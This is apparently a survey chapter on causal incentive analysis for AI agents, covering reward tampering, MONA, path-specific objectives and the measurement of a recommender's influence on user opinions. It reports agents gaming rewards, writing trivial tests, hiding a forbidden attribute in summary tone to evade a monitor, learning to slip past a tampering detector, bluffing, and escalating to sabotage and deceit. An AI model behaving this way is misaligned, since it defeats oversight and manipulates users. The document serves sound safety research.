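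The two actions are independent, so the corruption separates into its own term. That term vanishes because the last expectation is zero, which follows from probabilities summing to one. The argument assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, since some actions might raise only their own scores.

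They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An episode counts as tampering if the stored value is ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
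| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a reward it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to immediate approval, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled agent did as well as could be expected. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, which real designers would not have. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

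The detector caught 98% of episodes from an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues also found that an agent can learn to tamper even when its queries have no causal effect on the corruption. Their Q-learning method needs a correction that gives larger updates to rarely queried actions. Without it, the agent both tampers more and queries more about tampering when its policy favours tampering, so those queries tend to coincide with inflated scores. In a two-action example with 100 runs per method, the agent held the correct preference more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% of runs without it.

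If a diagram treats the query as the decision, it has no path from the query to the corruption, so there is no control incentive. Treating the whole policy as the decision reveals a control incentive, because the policy also chooses the action that the agent carries out. But even this diagram is the same with or without the correction, so it cannot show which version learns to tamper.

### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

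The method in *MONA* also optimises each action for its immediate score, but it does not decouple the action from the query. It targets "multi-step" reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later action to receive an undeserved reward.

The paper's causal analysis consists of two diagrams and a theorem about control incentives on later states and rewards, with a short proof that uses the graphical criterion. The theorem states that an ordinary agent "has" these incentives, but the criterion shows only that they are possible. The paper also says informally that an agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly, which describes value of control instead. Neither slip affects the conclusion about MONA, which follows because there is no path from later states to the current action's utility.

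The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on tests the agents never saw.

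In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored higher, with almost no penalties, by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. MONA scored about 0.4 both with and without the swap.

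The third task is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. Heath (2026) reproduced the result in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none.

MONA's diagram assumes that approval does not depend on later events. In another loan experiment, the researchers broke this assumption by passing each summary to a frozen model and using the reward for that model's decision as the approval score. The agent again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model detected it. In the diagram, this kind of approval restores a path from the action through later events to the agent's utility.

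An agent trained with MONA learns only the long-term strategies its overseer can recognise as good. The researchers doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that baffled experts at the time. They do not recommend the method for current systems. The loss in performance can be large when the overseer is itself a trained model. In the best such run in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the agent never exploited the camera but did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when approval came from an ideal overseer.

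MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that lists the expected test answers. Without an approval score, it would turn the recommender into the short-horizon version, which polarises users for one extra click on the same day. To prevent this, the overseer would have to mark polarising posts down by more than one click's worth of reward, which requires knowing that they are harmful.

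### Reward hacking in language models

By 2026, reward hacking was common among language-model agents. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit flaws in the tests. They also reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while referring to instructions that forbid it.

The 2019 diagrams already covered part of this. An agent that alters its tests uses the path through the reward function, and one that misleads a grader uses the path through the function's inputs. Hard-coding answers is different, because the tests are intact but reward the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues explicitly left that problem open.

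The diagrams could not predict how often agents would cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) uses coding tasks chosen to be hard enough to trigger reward hacking, but the diagram for an easier task would have the same arrows. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That improvement could have happened without anyone removing a path from action to reward.

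In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases expected reward, training favours agents that treat the rule as an obstacle. In the one-step recommender, polarising posts gain 3.1 clicks. With a penalty of 10 clicks, breaking a rule against such posts increases expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 31%. A monitor that catches half of all violations would deter the recommender, but if further training taught the recommender to get caught only 20% of the time, the same penalty would no longer deter it. Baum concludes that more training can make such a system less safe, as happened with the tampering detector in 2020.

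The diagrams may not capture some of the reported behaviour. *The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) describes Anthropic research in which reward hacking escalated into sabotage and deceit. A control incentive can explain sabotage only if it raises the agent's reward.

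## Removing the incentive to use a sensitive variable

A recommender that cannot tamper with its reward can still get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. Rewarding good opinions and penalising bad ones would require its designers to decide what users ought to believe. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt avoid that decision in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* by scoring each action as if it had no effect on users' opinions, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

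### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. The reward may be hard to write because people disagree, for example about which political views are better, or because designers don't trust themselves to describe the difference. A reward could also be illegal, for instance if it rewarded a trading agent for moving a market price, or unenforceable, if the agent can change the program that computes it. Designers may also simply want the agent not to try to influence something, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

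Leaving a sensitive variable out of the reward function doesn't remove the agent's incentive to use it, because the variable can still affect the reward indirectly. The recommender's reward counts only clicks, but users with extreme views click more, so the recommender can increase its reward by making users' views more extreme.

The method also needs the variable to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

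### The path-specific objective

A "delicate" Markov decision process splits the state at each step into a delicate part $Z_t$, such as the user's opinion, and a robust part $S_t$, such as how often the user visits. Both parts and the action can affect both parts of the next state, and the reward can depend on all of them.

The objective builds on Pearl's path-specific effect, which extends the natural indirect effect from a single intermediate variable to any chosen set of arrows. To score an action $a$, the designers pick a default action $\bar a$ and a set of arrows to ignore. The effect of choosing $a$ instead of $\bar a$ travels along the remaining arrows, while each ignored arrow carries the value it would have carried after $\bar a$. Farquhar and colleagues ignore the arrows from actions and robust states into later delicate states. If they ignored only the arrows from actions, the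 objective could still reward the recommender for changing users' opinions by getting them to visit more often.

Apart from a constant, the score for $a$ is then

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow at later steps, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ stands for the values the delicate variables would take after the default action. All other variables respond to $a$ as usual.

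Farquhar and colleagues prove that the control incentive disappears by reading the agent's incentives from a diagram without the ignored arrows. They can do this because an agent that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for ordinary reward in a world that lacks those arrows. In the pruned diagram, no directed path leads from the action to a delicate variable, so the graphical criterion rules out a control incentive on it. They note that the trained policy may still systematically affect the delicate variable as a side effect, since the real environment has the arrows.

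To train such an agent, designers simulate what follows each action, overwrite the delicate variables with baseline values and compute the reward from the result. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximises that reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the baseline values:

- **A trusted policy.** The designers simulate how the delicate variable would change if the agent followed that policy.
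- **A rule.** If they know how the variable tends to evolve by itself, they can write that down directly.
- **A fixed value.** If they expect little change, they can use the variable's current or initial value.

The baseline must not depend on anything the action affects, or the causal path would return. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that learning converges would then not apply. The recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 uses a fixed baseline, the user's original opinions, and earns reward for the clicks predicted from them.

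Over more than one step, experiments cannot determine the score. Suppose today's posts affect how often a user visits tomorrow, and those visits affect both tomorrow's clicks and the user's opinion the day after. Scoring today's posts requires the visits to take one value when they affect clicks and another when they affect opinion, but no user can visit at two rates at once. A simulator can compute the two cases separately. Without a simulator, further independence assumptions can determine the score, but they are cross-world assumptions, which no experiment can check.

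### One certificate, three recommenders

Expected clicks in the one-step recommender are $2+D+3\cdot O$. If calm posts are the default, polarising posts score 3.3, the average number of clicks they would get if users kept the opinions that calm posts would have produced. Calm posts still score 2.3, so the recommender keeps showing polarising posts, and the share of users with extreme opinions still rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

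Now suppose that polarising posts put users off slightly, so that clicks are $2-D+3\cdot O$. Ordinary training still chooses these posts, because the extra clicks from extreme users outweigh the loss. The new objective leaves out those extra clicks, so training on it avoids polarising posts. In a third version, users like polarising posts but click less once they become extreme, so clicks are $3+D-3\cdot O$.

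| Expected clicks | Ordinary score, polarising | Ordinary score, calm | New score, polarising | New score, calm | Effect of the new objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2+D+3\cdot O$ | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | None, it still polarises |
| $2-D+3\cdot O$ | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | It stops polarising |
| $3+D-3\cdot O$ | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | It starts polarising |

All three recommenders have the same diagram, so the same proof certifies that none of them has a control incentive on opinion under the new objective. In the first row, the certified recommender follows the same policy as the uncertified one. It polarises everyone and collects 5.4 clicks per user, including the 2.1 that the new objective does not count.

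The third row shows a worse result. The ordinary recommender had a control incentive that protected users, because it lost clicks when they became extreme. The new objective removes that incentive along with the harmful kind. The share of users with extreme opinions rises from 10% to 80%, and real clicks fall from 2.7 to 1.6.

If polarising posts directly add $b$ clicks and an extreme opinion adds $k$, ordinary training polarises when $b+0.7k$ is positive, while the new objective polarises when $b$ is positive. The method helps when the direct effect is negative but the gain from changed opinions would outweigh it under ordinary training.

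The baseline makes no difference to these choices, because the effects of posts and opinions add up. It matters when they interact. If polarising posts appeal only to extreme users, clicks might be $2-D+3\cdot D\cdot O$. With calm posts as the baseline, polarising posts score 1.3 and calm posts score 2, so the recommender chooses calm ones. If the platform used its existing, polarising policy as the baseline, polarising posts would score $2-1+2.4=3.4$ and calm ones 2. The recommender would then keep choosing polarising posts, even though it had no control incentive on opinion.

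### Experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable.

An ordinary agent barges and takes the short path. It earns 10 points, but gets −1 on a hidden score that deducts 11 for barging. The new objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1 on both scores. When the researchers made 10% of its actions random, the agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. It averaged 1.43 points and 0.9 on the hidden score.

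The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't aim to cause. It looks less attractive in a recommender. If polarising posts appeal only to extreme users, a system that updates its baseline to each user's current opinion would show calm posts to moderates but would show polarising posts to anyone it had accidentally made extreme.

The larger experiment reused Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Population-based training copies the best recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust. They changed only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it used baseline interests.

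Over 100 runs, all three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in interests. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15% longer. A baseline simulated with random recommendations did slightly better than the two simpler ones. Moving learners between copies of the environment, as Krueger and colleagues had done, reduced drift at first but increased it by the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

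None of the methods stopped users' interests from drifting. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics. So users' interests are not stable in this simulation, and removing the control incentive could not protect them.

### When is a variable stable?

Farquhar and colleagues observe that one example can prove a variable unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove. They think stability is more plausible for things that engineers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

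The puzzle box analogy makes the assumption look safer than it is. Random fumbling may never open the box, but a recommender's side effects are far from random, since training selects whichever posts get clicks and repeats them to millions of people. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that if the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise them, an agent that isn't trying to radicalise anyone will still do so systematically. They call such cases "incentivized side-effects" and leave them to future work. Two years later, Carey still considered it an open question when delicate variables are robust to unintended influence.

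*MONA* similarly warns that its training method removes the reward for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that a model won't attempt them, since the model may have learned to do so in some other way.

### The mace and the longsword

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise the different problem that even if the new objective would give the right answer, a learner may be unable to work it out from data.

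One example is an algorithm that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game. It can match a beginner with a skilled player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To discourage this, the designers reward the algorithm for the purchases that beginners would have made if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that is no better than a cheap longsword. With the original ranking restored, beginners would buy the longsword, so the algorithm gains nothing from the flashy opponent. If the expensive weapon is instead a mace, losing to it changes the beginner's ranking but also teaches the beginner how to use a mace. These two changes always occur together, so the algorithm has to predict what a player who has learned about maces but kept the original ranking would buy, without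 ever observing such a player. If it attributes the purchases to the new knowledge, it will predict that this player buys the mace, and it will keep choosing opponents who carry one.

The same thing can happen in the second recommender. Suppose posts fully determine opinion, and the true formula is $2-D+3\cdot O$. The data then contain only two cases: calm posts with moderate opinions and 2 clicks, and polarising posts with extreme opinions and 4 clicks. The formula $2+2D$ fits them equally well. With moderate opinions imposed, polarising posts get 1 click by the true formula but 4 by the false one, so a learner that learned the false formula would polarise everyone.

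With the original thresholds, the data are enough to distinguish the formulas, since 20% of users stay moderate after polarising posts and click only once. But this works only if someone can measure opinions, and if users who are hard to sway otherwise click like everyone else. Armstrong and Gorman also warn that the rare player who learns to use the mace but keeps the original ranking may be an artist who buys it for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of all players on that artist's behaviour.

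In the discussion below the post, Everitt agreed that a variable with no control incentive may still not be safe from the agent's influence, especially if it is correlated with utility. He said that the concept of a control incentive captures an agent's instrumental goals. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Everitt granted that there might be "some interesting subtleties lurking there".

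Everitt's reply is enough to defend the definition. In the mistaken learner's model, purchases depend on knowledge of the mace and not on the ranking, so the learner has no control incentive on the ranking. But the players face the same opponents and buy the same maces as they would under a manipulative algorithm. Armstrong and Gorman's example therefore shows that the method can fail as a safeguard even when the variable is stable and the objective is right. This failure doesn't affect designers who know the true functions, as they might in a simulator, but nobody knows those functions for real users.

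### Planning in a deliberately inaccurate world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, draws the pruned diagram and the real one separately. His agents learn in the real world but plan in a world that the designers have deliberately made inaccurate. The agent works out the best action for the planning world and then carries it out in the real one.

One of Holtman's agents makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can update its reward function. A naively designed agent would use the terminal to enter a function that gives $10^{10000}$ points per step. In Holtman's planning world, every later reward depends on the function already in place, so entering a new one doesn't increase the agent's reward, and it makes its ten paperclips. This resembles the current-reward-function designs that address reward tampering.

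Holtman says such a design removes a "direct" incentive but may leave "indirect" ones. For example, an agent with no direct reason to protect itself from a stop button might still block access to the button if it planned to threaten people into making paperclips. The agent could also do damage because it has learned a wrong model of the world or tries a random action while exploring. He therefore prefers to say that these designs "suppress" an incentive.

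An example in the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's post illustrates what suppression can achieve. A recommender plans a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click a post about cats with probability 0.5 and a first post about pandas with probability 0.4. Anyone who clicks a panda post becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks all the later ones. Five panda posts therefore average $5\times0.4=2$ clicks, while five cat posts average about 0.97. If the recommender ignores the change in opinion, it expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts and shows cats instead.

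Holtman acknowledges that the arrow from posts to opinions remains in the diagram, so if every available post changes opinions, no way of choosing among them will prevent that. He also doubts that a platform could build an accurate model of a user's original opinions from that user's clicks alone. Pooling data from many users makes it hard to separate opinions before and after the posts.

For the game, he suggests also imposing the beginner's original knowledge of maces. This blocks the route Armstrong and Gorman describe, provided the designers have thought of it. Each additional variable the designers treat this way weakens the algorithm's ability to increase purchases. He remarks that choosing opponents at random would be less cumbersome.

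Holtman's reply establishes that the method reduces how much an agent invests in manipulation. The first recommender shows that this reduction may have no effect on users. The third shows that the method can also suppress an incentive that was keeping users safe.

### Estimating shifts in preferences

All of these designs need an estimate of what users would have wanted without the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to make this estimate from records of what users saw and chose. They assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train a neural network to infer the preferences that best explain each user's choices. The network can then simulate how preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

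To judge a change, they compare it with "safe shifts", which they trust but do not claim are ideal. One option is no change. Another is the "natural" shift, which they approximate with the preferences users would develop if they saw random recommendations. They score the items users chose by the users' actual preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their natural preferences. The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of all three scores.

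| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by users' initial preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but kept preferences much closer to the safe shifts. The sum was also the training target, so its increase from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that the training worked.

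A more informative test trained the recommenders using only the learned model of users. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model overestimated the score of the unpenalised recommender from the table, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but ranked the systems correctly. All the users were simulated, however, and the researchers had chosen a setting in which manipulation is rewarded.

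Because this objective still counts actual engagement, it weakens the incentive to change preferences without removing it. If we add $\nu$ times the path-specific score to ordinary clicks in the second recommender, polarising posts score $3.4+1.3\nu$ and calm ones $2.3+2.3\nu$, so the recommender switches to calm posts once $\nu$ exceeds 1.1. In the first recommender, polarising posts score higher at every weight.

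A penalty can also fail because the recommender's model leaves out changes in users' preferences. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) reports that adding a harm penalty to the objective may then not change the optimal policy.

### Whose preferences should count?

The baseline is also an ethical choice, because it determines which version of a person the system serves. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. One of these, which they match to the work of Farquhar and colleagues, evaluates actions by the preferences people would have had without the system.

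One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek who longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he tried it. Left alone, he would never try and would keep his ambition. An assistant that judges everything by the preferences he would naturally have had pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is now miserable. Its objective leaves out the change in Derek, including his misery. The third recommender fails in the same way, because its objective doesn't count the clicks it loses when users become extreme.

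Carroll, Foote and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. If preferences must evolve exactly as they would without the system, then by definition the system does not influence them, but in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing.

A path-specific objective doesn't reward desirable influence either. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested one in two small games. In the first, a player who is occasionally weak can bluff to avoid an attack. An ordinary agent learned to bluff, but an agent trained with the path to its opponent's decision removed learned to play honestly. In the second game, the agent could earn points only by influencing another player's bet, which it could do with honest reports, though an occasional lie could earn more. The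 path-specific objective removed all influence on the bet, so the agent had nothing to learn. Sahbane and colleagues got the best honest policy in both games by checking each new policy for deception and rejecting those that failed. Their check runs through every possible situation and needs a safe policy to start from, so it may not scale beyond small games.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so designers should govern how those preferences evolve. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection, and they want limits on manipulation. They also review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps shape them, which complicates any attempt to record a user's "original" opinions with a survey. A path-specific objective does not meet their demand because it does not limit where opinions end up.

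### Path-specific objective or impact penalty

Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is deliberate manipulation, and an impact penalty when designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any drift from that behaviour. Given the numerical examples, designers who plan to use a path-specific objective should first check what the agent would do if it gained nothing from the delicate variable. If it would still show polarising posts, they need a penalty or a different reward. They should also check that the incentive they plan to remove isn't protecting users.

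An impact penalty can be combined with a path-specific objective. Alone, the penalty needs a weight of about 4.4 to stop the first recommender from polarising. The path-specific objective reduces the gain from polarising posts to the one click that they earn directly, so the combination needs a weight of only about 1.4. The penalty still gives the recommender a control incentive on opinion. A designer who accepted only systems without such an incentive would have to reject this recommender, which shows calm posts, and choose the version without the penalty, which changes the opinions of 70% of its users.

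## Measuring the size and direction of an agent's influence

To set an impact penalty, designers need to know how many users' opinions the recommender changes. The critical penalty weight was about 4.4 in the original model and about 3.4 in the rival one, although no randomised trial can distinguish the two models. Designers therefore need quantities that an experiment can estimate. These should preferably have a sign to show the direction of influence, because a recommender that calms users can have the same impact as one that radicalises them.

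### What a trial leaves open

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* sorts causal questions into three layers, which it labels seeing, doing and imagining. A randomised trial belongs to the second layer, since it compares one group of users who see calm posts with another group who see polarising posts. Control and impact incentives belong to the third layer, because their definitions compare the same user in two incompatible situations. Carey thinks this may matter little when an analyst only wants to use the diagram to rule out an incentive. He concludes that computing an incentive's strength from realistic data requires either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

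In the recommender, a large trial fixes the chance of an extreme opinion at 0.1 after calm posts and 0.8 after polarising posts. Let $a$ be the share of users who would become extreme only after polarising posts, and $b$ the share who would become extreme only after calm posts. The trial tells us that $a-b=0.7$. It also tells us that $b$ is at most 0.1, since only 10% of users become extreme after calm posts. The share whose opinion differs between the two policies is therefore

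$$a+b = 0.7+2b, \qquad \text{which lies between } 0.7 \text{ and } 0.9.$$

The original model is at the bottom of this range and the rival is at the top. Recruiting more users would not narrow the range. The reason, which *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives in medical terms, is that nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them.

An assumption can narrow the range. Suppose no user would stay moderate if shown polarising posts but become extreme if shown calm ones. Then $b=0$ and the share is 0.7. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) lists such assumptions alongside real trials as ways to sharpen an estimate, and assigns a cost to making them. For a recommender, the cost of assuming monotonicity seems high, because some users may well recoil from polarising posts.

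*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses when physical operations can produce samples of a counterfactual quantity. One obstacle is that some quantities, such as the impact on opinion, require two versions of the same variable for the same individual. A simulator can get around this by replaying a user with the same random noise. Chen, Wang and Li do this with simulated robots in *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026), copying a state and running each candidate action from it. But the result from a simulator of users would depend on what its programmer had assumed about the noise. It would be 0.7 if the simulator contained the original model and 0.9 if it contained the rival.

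### When the indirect effect is computable

The size of the control incentive is easier to pin down than the impact. It depends on the average clicks of users who see polarising posts but hold the opinion that calm posts would have produced. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, set out a standard list of assumptions that make this kind of average computable. Besides requiring that the recorded outcomes match the model's potential outcomes, they amount to the following:

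- The platform assigns posts at random, or at random among users with the same recorded traits.
- Among users who see the same posts and share those traits, no unrecorded factor influences both opinion and clicks.
- Both opinions occur after both kinds of post.
- The clicks a user would make with polarising posts and a given opinion are independent of the opinion that user would hold after calm posts. This is cross-world independence.

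With no recorded traits to adjust for, the average is then

$$\sum_o \mathbb{E}[U\mid D=1,O=o]\;P(O=o\mid D=0) = 3\times0.9+6\times0.1 = 3.3.$$

Subtracting this from 5.4 gives the indirect effect of 2.1 clicks. The formula uses only ordinary averages, so it also gives 2.1 in the rival model. This answer is correct in both models because clicks depend only on the posts and the opinion. The rival model satisfies all four assumptions and still has an impact of 0.9, so independence assumptions determine the size of the control incentive but not the impact.

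Cross-world independence can fail even when a trial looks sound. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, imagine a gene that slows walking in older people who have not had knee-replacement surgery. In those who have had surgery, the gene instead worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life. The gene never affects both walking speed and quality of life within the same group, so it is not an ordinary confounder. But it links the walking speed people would have without surgery to the quality of life they would have with surgery.

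The recommender could have a similar problem. Suppose the 10% of users who become extreme after calm posts share a hidden trait. Polarising posts make 80% of users extreme with or without the trait, but an extreme opinion then adds 12 clicks for users with the trait and 2 for everyone else. Clicks after calm posts are calculated as before. An extreme opinion still adds 3 clicks on average after polarising posts, so the trial's averages are unchanged and the formula still gives an indirect effect of 2.1. But if users saw polarising posts and kept the opinions they would have had after calm posts, only those with the trait would be extreme. The average across all users would be $3+0.1\times12=4.2$ clicks, so the true indirect effect is only 1.2.

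According to Andrews and Didelez, checking the assumption directly would require a crossover trial without carryover effects. The platform would have to show a user polarising posts, return the user to exactly the earlier state, and then show calm posts. Such a reset is hardly possible with opinions. The assumption also fails if the posts affect another variable that influences both opinion and clicks, such as how often a user visits.

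Without cross-world independence, we can still calculate bounds. Suppose the outcome is whether a user returns the next day, and that after polarising posts 30% of moderate users and 60% of extreme users return. Calm posts would leave 90% of users moderate. This group must overlap with the 30% who would return after polarising posts if they were moderate, and the overlap is 20% to 30% of all users. By the same reasoning, the 10% whom calm posts would make extreme and the 60% who would return if they were extreme overlap in 0% to 10% of all users. So if users saw polarising posts but held the opinions that calm posts would have given them, between 20% and 40% would return. The actual return rate after polarising posts is 54%, so the indirect effect is between 14 and 34 percentage points. Assuming independence would give 21 points, but the effect is positive even without that assumption. Bounds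 are often wider than this, and many include zero.

Nabi and Benkeser suggest another solution, which uses a trait fixed before the trial that reveals which opinion each user would hold after one kind of post. For the recommender, the trait would have to identify everyone whom polarising posts would make extreme, and users without it would have to stay moderate whatever they saw. We could then compute the average number of clicks users would make if they saw calm posts but held the opinions that polarising posts would have produced. This is a different average from the 3.3 above. In the original model, having $N$ of at most 8 is such a trait, and the average is $0.8\times5+0.2\times2=4.4$ clicks. Calm posts actually get 2.3, so this version of the indirect effect is also 2.1. In the rival model, this trait fails because calm posts make half of the users without it extreme, and a trial that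 recorded the trait would show this. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such traits are plausible in most settings.

### A divergence between distributions

Carey's alternative measure of impact, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. For opinions after polarising posts and after calm posts, it is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}\approx1.36 \text{ nats}.$$

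A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The original and rival models give the same answer.

The divergence does not show whether the share of extreme users rose or fell. A recommender that reduced it from 90% to 20% would also score 1.36. The order of the policies matters too, because measuring from calm to polarising posts gives 1.15. If calm posts never made anyone extreme, the divergence would be infinite even if polarising posts made only one user in a million extreme. A designer can use the divergence to detect that a distribution has changed, but it is hard to set a threshold that corresponds to a meaningful effect on users.

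### Two signed effects

Two ordinary causal effects carry more information. One is the policy's effect on the variable, compared with the baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[O\mid do(D=1)]-\mathbb{E}[O\mid do(D=0)] = 0.8-0.1=+0.7.$$

The other is the variable's effect on utility while the posts stay the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=1,O=1)]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid do(D=1,O=0)] = 6-3=+3.$$

Their product is 2.1 clicks, the same as the indirect effect. The signs distinguish recommenders that behave identically. All three in this table show polarising posts, and all three have a divergence of 1.36:

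| Recommender | Posts on opinion | Opinion on utility | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, clicks $2+D+3\cdot O$ | +0.7 | +3 | +2.1 |
| Short-horizon, only same-day clicks count | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme users click less, clicks $3+3\cdot D-3\cdot O$ | +0.7 | −3 | −2.1 |

The original recommender gains from making users extreme, the short-horizon one gains nothing, and the last one loses. The control incentive alone puts the first and last rows in the same class. The product alone isn't enough either, because a system that calmed users and gained from calm ones would also score $(-0.7)\times(-3)=+2.1$.

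Unlike the graphical criteria, these two numbers are not linked to the incentive definitions by any theorem. They are standard causal effects put to a new use. Chen and colleagues do related work, but they measure the effects of actions, not incentives. For each action, they take the distribution of future events and subtract the average distribution over all the available actions, so events that the action makes more likely than average get a positive number and those it makes less likely get a negative one. If the average weights both kinds of post equally, polarising posts score +0.35 for an extreme opinion and −0.35 for a moderate one. This method would also work for opinions that don't lie on a single scale, where "up" and "down" have no meaning.

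### When the product misleads

The product equals the indirect effect in the recommender because posts and opinion add to clicks separately. Suppose instead that an extreme opinion adds clicks only when the posts are polarising:

$$U=2+D+3\cdot D\cdot O.$$

An experimenter who sets opinions while showing polarising posts finds an effect of +3 and a product of 2.1, but with calm posts both are zero. The indirect effect also has one version for each kind of post. Nabi and Benkeser note that these versions generally differ if the effect of opinions depends on which posts are shown, and agree otherwise. The control incentive holds the agent's own decision fixed, so the experimenter should set opinions while showing the posts that the trained agent chooses.

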